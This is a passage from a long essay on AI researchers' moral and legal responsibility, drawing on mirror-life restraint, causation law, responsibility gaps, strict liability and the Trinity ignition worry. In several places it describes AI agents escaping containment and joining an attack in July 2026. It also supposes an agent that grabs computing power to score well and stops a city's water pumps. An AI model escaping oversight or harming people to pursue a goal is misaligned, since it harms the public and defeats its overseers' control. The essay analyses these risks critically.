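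They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The World Health Organization (WHO) quotes the passage in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Their position goes further than that of the Asilomar participants, who thought good enough containment would make most experiments acceptable. Two of the 38 explained why in Think Global Health: designers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but somebody with moderate training in molecular biology could then remove that safeguard.

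In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a new Asilomar meeting signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. By the middle of the year, the two authors knew of no scientist who still aimed to create it. More than 300 people attended a conference in Paris in June, in person or online. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. But *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported in February 2026 that major scientific bodies had still not introduced a moratorium. By July, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had jointly declared that mirror organisms should never be created (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026).

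Speakers at a US National Academies workshop, however, noted that much was uncertain and that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. One view expressed there was that it was "currently premature" to identify measures for reducing the risk. Ireland reports that simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that it is less certain the bacteria could evade the immune system. Scientists could test this with mirror molecules, without making a mirror bacterium.

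Scientists have given up very little so far by refusing to build mirror cells. In 2019 the American government awarded two grants totalling almost $4 million for work towards them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Drew Endy, another of the 38, told Stanford University (2024) that trying to build a mirror cell would cost about $500 million and that nobody had organised such an effort. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living cell, and WHO expects that chemical methods could make enough of them.

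The line between a mirror molecule and a living mirror cell is clear, but it is harder to say which steps towards a cell scientists should avoid. Biologists disagree, for example, about whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It would help manufacturers make mirror proteins, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. At a discussion reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva foundation, argued for narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules.

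The agreement not to create mirror life has not really been tested, because scientists cannot yet create it. WHO thinks that ability is at least a decade away. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that some scientists may pursue it anyway, perhaps because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. It calls for countries to act before the first mirror organism exists, since containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds.

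### Whether AI researchers could hold back in the same way

AI development partly meets the first condition. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, and their leaders could fit in one room, as most of the people using recombinant DNA could in 1975. But the companies compete much more fiercely than those scientists did, and smaller groups can build on published methods and models.

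Holding back would clearly be more expensive for AI developers than it was for biologists. A biologist who gave up on mirror bacteria lost a research project, whereas a frontier developer that stopped making more capable models might lose its business, and its employees, who often own shares, could lose money too. The organisers of the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments were lucky to act before an industry had grown up around the technique. AI researchers would have to hold back after investors have already spent enormous sums in the hope of more capable models.

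A clear line is also harder to draw for AI than for mirror life, because a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it, while someone building a mirror cell would know years beforehand what they were making. Developers could agree not to build a system that can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission. This would resemble the ban on making a mirror cell, but a model might acquire the ability while its developers were training it for something else, such as finding faults in software. A rule that applied earlier, for example to all models above a certain size, would be easier to check but would stop much harmless work, which is also the objection to banning mirror ribosomes.

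Substitutes look more promising. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can help develop a drug without being able to use a web browser. A company can run a general model without internet access, or make it wait for a person to approve each step. These measures are a little like splitting a gene drive, since they separate the things a system would need to spread. They don't give customers everything they want, because part of an agent's appeal is that it can work unsupervised. Unlike half a gene drive, an agent may also find a way around the separation, as the events at OpenAI in 2026 showed.

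These conditions help explain when scientists have held back, but they don't determine whether scientists should. If mirror bacteria became profitable, making them would be just as dangerous, and biologists would have the same reason not to. The large sums at stake in AI make restraint less likely and may make it harder for one company to hold back alone, but they do not by themselves weaken the duty to do so.

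### A known duty, and what AI adds

Biologists have accepted for half a century that anyone who makes something that can spread must contain it, and that the containment must be in place before the experiment begins. Many now add that nobody should make it if no containment would be good enough. This duty doesn't depend on anyone misusing the work, so it fits an escaping AI system better than the theory of dual-use research does. AI researchers who build a system that might spread beyond human control would have the same duty. It may be stricter than the one nuclear scientists had, but they would share it with anyone who works on mirror cells.

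AI differs from these organisms because it might act against its containment. Bacteria become resistant to a drug without knowing that anyone is trying to kill them, because the drug kills the vulnerable ones and the survivors breed. An AI agent can read about the barriers around it, try a dozen ways past them in an afternoon, and perhaps behave differently when it detects a test.

The reasoning behind the gene-drive rule may not hold for an AI agent. If each of two barriers fails once in a thousand times, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together only once in a million times. It is reasonable to treat the failures as unrelated for mosquitoes kept in London, because an open door does not affect whether they could survive the climate outside. But an agent clever enough to get through one barrier may well be clever enough to get through the next, so the chance that both fail could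 be much closer to one in a thousand. It would also be harder to match containment to the estimated risk, as the Asilomar participants recommended, because a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable successor.

So far the evidence that AI systems will resist containment is mixed. OpenAI's agents got around their barriers in July, but nobody has shown that they tried to avoid being switched off. If later systems don't resist containment, AI researchers should take roughly the same precautions as a careful biologist. If they do, researchers would need barriers that hold against a system that searches for gaps, and they would have to estimate that system's abilities before they finished building it.

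## Who answers for harm that no person chose

According to premise 3, AI researchers would bear more of the responsibility for an escape than physicists do for a bombing, because they could not point to a president who chose the harm. Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that if nobody chose or foresaw what a machine did, it would be unfair to blame anyone for it, including its makers.

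### When a later choice shifts the blame

To decide who caused a harm, a court usually first asks whether it would have happened without the defendant's act. That test alone is too broad, because even the birth of a murderer's grandmother would count as a cause of the murder. Courts therefore also ask whether the act was closely enough connected with the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to describe the common-sense principles behind the answers. Suppose a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the fire. But if the flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, Hart and Honoré hold that the stranger caused it and the smoker did not. They treat the cases differently because the stranger's act was free, deliberate and informed,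 while a breeze is not an act.

Premise 3 assumes that the person who uses a bomb is like the stranger and that an escaping AI system is like the breeze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists what English and American courts require before a later act breaks the chain between an earlier act and a harm. Slightly condensed, the later person must

- act after the first person, in a way that makes a real difference to the harm;
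- have a motive that the first person did not supply;
- be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm and sometimes by being reckless, but not merely negligent;
- act voluntarily, which excludes sleepwalkers and people acting under threat; and
- be a responsible agent, which excludes small children and people who are insane or very drunk.

An old Kentucky case shows how much the third condition matters. A railway company carelessly derailed a tank car, petrol ran into the street, and a man set it alight. The court held that the company was liable if he had only been lighting a cigar, but not if he had started the fire on purpose. Under the same rule, an executive who releases an AI system too early, or a customer who gives it a careless order, would normally share the blame with the people who built the system.

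A supplier who knows what his customer intends is a problem for Hart and Honoré's principle. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had sold the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS. The SS had freely chosen to murder people with it, but the court still convicted the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, both of whom had known what the gas was for, and sentenced them to death. It acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, unless he had been in a position to influence or prevent the supply. On that reasoning, a junior engineer who can change nothing is in a very different position from the head of her company, even if they know the same things.

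The principle also fails to protect people who were supposed to keep the wrongdoer out. In 1948 an English court made a decorator pay for stolen jewellery because he had left his customer's front door unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper. According to *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, most American courts have moved further in this direction and now mainly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the later act in general terms, even if it was a crime. In one case, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed into a construction site and knocked a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The court let a jury decide whether the contractor should have protected the site better. Some courts still give a criminal's choice more weight, but it no longer excuses everyone whose earlier conduct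 contributed to the harm.

This excuse is especially weak for the Manhattan Project scientists because they were working with the government that dropped the bomb, whereas Hart and Honoré's stranger was not working with the smoker. The scientists could reply that many of them had joined to stop Germany from getting a bomb first, and had never agreed to the destruction of Japanese cities. But they had reason to expect that a government might use a weapon on which it had spent about two billion dollars.

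Several people can also each be fully to blame for the same harm. Two robbers who kill a shopkeeper together are each guilty of a whole murder, and a third robber would not have made either of them less guilty. So if there is no president to make the later choice, the blame he would have had does not pass to the maker. The maker only loses the excuse that someone else chose, which was always weak if he knew how other people would use his work.

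### One disaster in three versions

Suppose an AI agent shuts down the computers that run a city's water supply, and 50 people die before engineers can restart the pumps.

Suppose a terrorist told the agent to do it. He acted freely and intended the deaths, so his act meets every condition for breaking the chain of causation. Whether the developer shares the blame depends on what it knew and did. If its own tests had shown that the model could break into water systems, and it released the model without safeguards, the developer is like the decorator who left the door unlocked. If it had tested the model thoroughly and the terrorist needed great ingenuity to get round the safeguards, the terrorist bears most or all of the blame.

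Now suppose there was no terrorist. A security consultant told the agent to find out by Monday whether anyone could shut down the pumps, said it could use any means, and went home for the weekend. The agent tested this by shutting them down. The consultant was careless but meant no harm, so the developer cannot pass all the blame to him. Customers give vague orders every day, and a company that sells an agent to work unsupervised should expect them. How they share the blame would depend partly on whether the developer had warned customers not to leave the agent alone with a live system.

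Finally, suppose that nobody had mentioned water. The developer was training an agent to solve mathematical problems, and the agent began to collect computing power because this helped it score well. It got onto the internet, took over the water company's machines and stopped the pump software to make room for its own calculations. There is no user to blame. The water company may have had poor security, but the other people who might be to blame are all at the developer: whoever decided to run the training, whoever designed the containment, and anyone who saw warning signs and ignored them. If they were careless, they cannot point to anyone who chose the harm, as premise 3 describes. If they took every reasonable precaution, it is not obvious that they are to blame.

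A developer is not always more to blame when an agent causes harm by acting on its own goal than when a person misuses it. A company that knowingly leaves a dangerous model open to terrorists has behaved worse than one that trains a mathematical agent with great care and has bad luck. Whether a person chose the harm affects who else people can blame, but the developer's own share of the blame depends mostly on how careful it was.

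Blaming "the developer" also doesn't settle which of its people are to blame. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as an especially severe case of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people influence a system that it is extremely hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. A thousand people might have worked on the mathematical agent, most without seeing the containment plan, yet Premise 3 refers to "those who did the work" as if they were one person.

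### Whether the machine could be the intervening agent

An AI agent that attacks a water company looks a little more like a stranger who pours petrol on someone else's fire than like a breeze that spreads it. The agent acts last, makes the decisive difference, and does so without instructions. If it counted as an intervening agent, its makers could escape blame because of the independence that makes it dangerous.

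Porter and colleagues report a consensus that AI systems lack the kind of agency that moral or legal responsibility requires. Philosophers give various reasons, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues' own reason is that AI systems are not voluntary actors, because they cannot choose to act differently. On this view, an AI system fails the last two conditions for breaking the chain. Its actions would not excuse its makers, just as a six-year-old who burns down a barn does not excuse the adult who gave her the matches.

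The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 complicates this slightly, because some of OpenAI's agents joined in while others refused. That difference is weak evidence that any of them chose freely, since language models usually pick their next word partly at random, and the agents had worked on different tasks and read different messages.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, is more open to future machines bearing responsibility. She thinks a system that learned to act out of real concern for others could bear a minimal share, though she calls the argument speculative. Even then, its makers would probably not be excused. A later agent's act excuses an earlier person only if the later agent's motive did not come from that person, and an AI system's motives, so far as it has any, come largely from its training. Parents also shape their children's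 motives and aren't blamed for what those children do as adults, but a system's makers, unlike parents, can test it in a million situations before release and withhold it if it fails.

Some American writers have suggested that a learning machine may behave so unpredictably that courts would treat its conduct as a new cause of the harm and excuse the developer. According to the *Texas Law Review* note, this defence will probably fail. The note quotes Judge Richard Posner's observation that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger. The zoo had a duty to keep the tiger in, so the tiger's behaviour is what it had to guard against. This reasoning holds whether or not the tiger, or the AI system, is an agent.

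California has written much the same answer into law. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's text, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

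### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that when a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame a machine's operator or manufacturer because one of them could control it and predict what it would do. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so sometimes neither of them can. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody could justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

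Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Blaming the aircraft would be pointless, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. If Matthias and Sparrow are right, makers would be less to blame when their machine acts by itself, which is the opposite of premise 3.

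Porter replies by tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision. People already do this with a drunk driver, who may have been unable to control his car when he crashed but was able to decide whether to drink. In her account, the decision that matters is to delegate a task to the machine. One of her examples is a robot that helps elderly people stand up in a well-run care home. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way, a lawnmower starts up outside, and the combination somehow makes the robot wrench his shoulders. Nobody could have predicted this, but Porter still attributes the harm both to the people who put the robot to work and to those who designed and approved it.

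She does not conclude that all of them are to blame, though they would be if they had been negligent or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk to residents. A robot that spares residents and staff a lot of painful lifting may well justify that risk. It is harder to say what would justify a risk to millions of people who gain little from the system and never agreed to it. Porter's approach also fits the careless consultant better than the mathematical agent, because nobody delegated any task involving water. But the developer did decide to train the agent and to rely on a particular containment, and that is probably enough to trace the harm back to the developer.

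In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that can cover new technology. People can demand an explanation and insist on changes, as well as blame, even when nobody had full control. This is true of most ordinary accidents, but it doesn't quite answer Sparrow's worry, because the families of the dead soldiers may want to know who was to blame as well as what the army will do differently.

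In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs is willing to suppose that responsibility gaps exist, but questions whether they matter. He argues that defenders of the idea have not made clear when a gap arises, and that the main reasons for worrying about gaps, including Sparrow's concern about the rules of war, are weaker than they seem. A country can compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

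These replies leave at most a small gap in responsibility, for cases in which the makers took all the care they should have, had a good enough reason to run the risk, and were unlucky. People already accept that nobody is to blame for some deaths in surgery. But makers who know they cannot predict a system are not blameless merely because they failed to predict what it did, since they could have taken its unpredictability into account before they switched it on.

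### How people assign blame in experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people judge such cases. In five online experiments, British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts and caused millions of dollars in losses. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

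In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a hacking story, which roughly match the three versions of the water disaster. When a malicious user ordered the hacking, participants gave him an average blame score of 87 and the AI system 47. When he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking by itself, they gave him 50 and the system 74. When he told it about his political ambitions and it chose both the goal and the hacking, they gave him 49 and the system 73. The standardised effect sizes for the gap between user and system were 0.96, 0.48 and 0.44. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

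When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that a machine gave the order and a man did the hacking, participants blamed the man more than the machine, whether or not the order mentioned hacking. When the order was vague, they rated his blame above 90 and the machine's below 30.

None of these stories mentioned the developer, but another experiment, with a final sample of 159 people, included one. In one version, the user was malicious, and the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks but released it to beat competitors. In the other, the user made the vague request and went shopping, and the developer had not done enough security testing. The table gives the average scores.

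| | Causal role, malicious user | Blame, malicious user | Causal role, vague request | Blame, vague request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |
| AI system | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily although it was far removed from the theft. After the vague request, they blamed it much more than the user (effect size 1.55) and somewhat more than the AI system (0.46). They also blamed the user less than participants in the earlier experiment had when the story left out the developer, though that difference was only just statistically significant. They blamed the AI system about as much as the earlier participants had.

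These results partly fit premise 3, since people do hold developers responsible for what an autonomous system does. But the premise also implies that a developer should get less blame when a malicious user chose the harm. The developer got 78 with a malicious user and 82 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer's conduct also differed between the two cases, and knowingly releasing a dangerous system may be worse than skipping tests, which could have hidden an effect of the user's choice. Carro and Lagnado left out the cases that would best test the premise. They did not test a developer who had done nothing wrong, and they did not include the developer in the story where the system set its own goal.

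The findings are also limited because all the scenarios involved the theft of money from one invented bank, and the vague-request version told participants that the system "took the initiative", which may have encouraged them to treat it as a person. Wording clearly affected participants' judgments. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. After the vague request, the user's causal score was 25 with this description, compared with 51 when another group read about a single system, although he had done the same thing in both cases.

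A man's real responsibility is unlikely to halve when somebody describes his software in more detail. The experiments are evidence of what people think, and people can be wrong about responsibility, as they were when courts tried pigs for murder. Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, but Matthias and Sparrow claimed that blaming anyone would be unfair, and showing that people do it anyway doesn't refute that. The results are more useful for predicting what juries and voters would do after a real disaster. They would probably not let the developer blame its machine.

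### Liability without blame

Judges dealt with dangerous things that move by themselves long before computers existed. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts underneath and flooded his neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but he had to pay. Under the rule from the case, anyone who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk. The owner of a tiger is similarly liable for what it does, even if he thought the cage was strong. American courts apply the same idea to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain very risky even with reasonable care.

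Lawyers call this strict liability, because the victim does not have to prove fault. The 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that people answer for harm done by their animals, buildings and fires because they bear the risk of that harm, even if they did not cause it themselves. Someone who trains an AI system that might escape seems a good candidate for strict liability too.

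Strict liability also gives premise 3 some support. The rule in *Rylands* made a mill owner liable for water that escaped on its own, but it has an exception for the deliberate act of a stranger. In 1913, for example, judges in London excused the occupier of a building from paying for a flood because an unknown person had maliciously blocked a basin and left the tap running. English judges thus kept something like Hart and Honoré's distinction even where liability did not depend on fault.

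Under international conventions adopted in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident and, with few exceptions, nobody else is. Because of this rule, which lawyers call channelling, victims do not have to find out whether the reactor's designer, a parts supplier or a plant employee was at fault, and suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add that an operator with inadequate security remains liable when somebody else causes the harm. They think AI companies should likewise stay responsible for harm their systems later cause, even through misuse.

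Channelling decides who pays, and it exempts the physicists and engineers who designed the reactor from paying anything. It would be odd to infer that they had no moral duty to design it well. Channelling also doesn't transfer easily to all AI. A company that trains a model and runs it on its own computers is both designer and operator. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, there may be thousands of operators, few of whom could pay for a disaster.

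Even the largest company could not pay for the damage from a big enough disaster. Suppose a company worth \$500 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing \$50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is \$50 trillion ÷ 1,000, or \$50 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only \$0.5 billion, and a company that cared only about money would take far too much risk. The United States accepted a version of this problem in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability at the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

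### The duty before the event

Forward-looking responsibility does not depend on blame. Someone who finds an unexploded bomb in her garden has to keep people away and call the police, even though it is not her fault. Her duty would be just as strong if nobody could ever find out who dropped the bomb. So a responsibility gap after an AI disaster would not mean that the researchers had been free to do as they liked beforehand.

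Researchers who leave out a precaution they should have taken are at fault even if no harm follows, and if harm does follow because of it, they are to blame for that too. They are free of blame for the harm only if they did what they should have done. So the duty to take precautions still matters even though some harms may be nobody's fault, and researchers can't use that possibility as an excuse for doing less.

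Sparrow used the gap to argue for restraint. He thought that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, so armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible. The philosopher Christian List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed in advance to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that agreements to transfer liability work only by applying ordinary principles about the responsibility of groups. He concludes that AI needs no special norms, which counts against the idea that AI researchers have a different kind of duty.

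Premise 3 is more convincing as a claim about prevention than as a claim about blame. After the physicists had done their work, a president or an officer such as Stanislav Petrov could still prevent a disaster. If an AI system could escape and nobody could then stop it, only precautions taken before the escape would help, and its makers would be among the few people able to take them. How much more AI researchers owe than the physicists did therefore depends on how likely it is that other people could still step in, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

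## Foreseeing the danger and exposing others to it

Nobody is at fault for failing to guard against a harm that no one could have foreseen. The first half of premise 4 is that AI researchers can foresee an escape from human control. Few of them could say how or when it would happen, or in whose laboratory, so the premise is true only if foreseeing that it could happen is enough. Even then, foreseeing a small chance of disaster may not oblige anyone to act, since people put each other at a small risk of death whenever they drive.

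### What a scientist has to know to be at fault

Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, approaches the problem using two definitions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. (Thomas Douglas, who named scientific isolationism, is a different person, but both reject it.) A person is reckless if she knowingly creates an unreasonable risk to herself or others, and negligent if she creates such a risk without knowing it but ought to have known. Suppose a man sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. He is negligent if he never considers how to control the fire, and reckless if he sees the danger and lights it anyway. In both cases he is responsible for what burns beyond his property.

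Neither definition requires the harm to be likely. The risk only has to be unreasonable, which depends on both its size and the reason for taking it. Speeding through a city may be justified to get a badly injured passenger to a hospital, but not for fun.

Feinberg thought people could be negligent if they weighed a risk too hastily, refused to acknowledge its size or never thought about it at all. They could also be negligent if they weighed it conscientiously but judged it badly. So an AI researcher who sincerely believes her system is safe can still be at fault if her reasons are poor enough.

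Courts usually ask how much thought a reasonable person would have given the risk in the same circumstances. Heather Douglas thinks this standard is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because they belong to close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work. By that standard, no one at a frontier developer can claim not to have known that a system might escape human control. Wiener wrote about the possibility in 1960, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A researcher may still think the danger is negligible, but she needs a good reason to reject such a well-known warning.

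The American judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner is negligent if he leaves out a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. If *L* is large enough, nobody needs to know *P* very accurately. Suppose a company could improve its containment for \$100 million, and an escape would kill a million people. If each death counts as a loss of \$10 million, a fairly typical figure in American cost-benefit analysis, *L* is \$10 trillion. The improvement is then worth its price if it lowers the probability of escape by more than 1 in 100,000. People who disagree about whether the danger is 1 per cent or 10 per cent can agree on that.

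They may not agree about whether to build the system at all. Giving it up would mean losing benefits worth far more than \$100 million, perhaps including new medicines, so the answer could easily depend on whether the danger is 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent. Rough foresight of the danger is therefore a better basis for a duty to restrain the system than for a duty not to build it.

Heather Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty to take care that drivers have, but that it is a heavier burden for scientists because they can do more harm and usually work on unfamiliar ground. If she is right, AI researchers might have a stricter duty than nuclear scientists, but not a different kind of duty. She also doubts that scientists could hand the whole burden to someone else. An overseer would have to follow the research at every stage and be able to overrule the scientists, which would leave them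 very little autonomy. Sometimes only the scientists can see the danger, and one of her examples of this comes from the Manhattan Project.

### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer met a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to discuss how to build a bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. The year before, Enrico Fermi had suggested to Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium. Teller now asked whether it could also start fusion in the air.

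Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which the science writer John Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into oxygen and carbon and release energy:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ¹⁶O + ¹²C + energy

If each reaction released enough heat to cause more, one explosion would have started a fire that spread through the whole atmosphere and that nobody could stop. For a short time, the physicists therefore faced something like the danger in premise 2.

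Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Meanwhile, Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought it quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too once he got back.

Bethe (1946) explained the physics to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, so they fuse only if they collide very hard, which requires enormous heat. The air around an atomic bomb reaches about a million degrees. Bethe put the centre of the sun at 20 million degrees, and even there hydrogen takes billions of years to burn. The sun stays hot because its radiation escapes slowly, whereas a small volume of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once.

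Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report, LA-602. They compared the rate at which burning nitrogen would produce energy with the rate at which the hot air would lose it, and called the ratio a safety factor:

*S* = energy lost ÷ energy produced

The reaction dies out if *S* is greater than 1. When they did not know a quantity, they used the most dangerous value that seemed possible. For example, they assumed that every contact between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. Even so, the lowest value of *S* was about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than any bomb then under consideration could reach. Another effect, which Compton had discovered in the 1920s, would remove still more energy. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so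 more work was highly desirable.

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, holds up LA-602 as a model for AI safety in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015), but he dates the report to six months before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. He is right that the physicists studied the danger before Trinity, since Bethe had made his calculation and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier paper in 1943. But they did not rely on the careful report he admires when they set off the bomb.

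Critics still disagree about whether the test was reckless. An opinion article, CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), calls it "spectacular recklessness", partly because Fermi had worried that unknown phenomena might appear in such extreme heat. But Heather Douglas uses it as an example of scientists taking their responsibilities seriously. Bethe told Horgan that during the test he worried only that the bomb might fizzle. Soon after the war he had been more guarded, telling a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere was "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the explosion. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped oversee the project, saw a flash that lasted much longer than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

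By Feinberg's definitions, the physicists were probably not reckless about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. They had identified the danger, and well-tested physics gave them strong reasons to dismiss it. Their secrecy is harder to defend, because it meant that a few scientists decided for everyone alive that the danger was small enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he could find no sign that they had told President Roosevelt or Truman.

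### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from an interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. He told her it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. PJ Media's *Robert Oppenheimer and the Time He Thought That Detonating the A-Bomb Would* (2025) repeats one version, in which he wanted the project to continue only if calculations put the chance of destroying the world below three in a million. In Horgan's version, he approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The first figure is nine times the second. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the air.

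There is a further reason to doubt that anyone calculated such a figure. A safety factor is not a probability. If *S* is 1.6 and the assumptions are right, there is no fire at all, so any remaining chance of one comes from the possibility that the physicists made a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) sets out how to allow for this:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if the argument is sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if it is flawed) × *P*(flawed)

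If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the risk from a flawed argument alone is 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. Physicists do make such mistakes, as the Castle Bravo test showed. Three in a million is more believable as a limit Compton set, or later thought he had set, than as a measurement. It is still remarkable as a limit, because it means he was prepared to give up the bomb during a war against Hitler if the chance of destroying the world was any higher.

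Later scientists accepted looser limits. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, describes the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that an American government laboratory started up in 2000. Critics feared it might create a particle of "strange matter" that would slowly convert the Earth into strange matter too. One model put the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000, which the laboratory's experts called "a comfortable margin of error", though a second version of their report lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000. These figures were upper limits, and the real chance may have been zero. But American regulators often step in when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

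### What AI researchers expect

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI developers calculate a number like Compton's. Their "Compton constant" is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Tegmark wanted several companies to agree on a method and do the calculation, because that could create political pressure for safety measures. He thought it was not enough for them to say "we feel good about it", according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

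Many AI researchers have already given probabilities, but did not calculate them as Tegmark wants. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that this would happen specifically because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way of reaching the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but a real calculation would not have given such a result.

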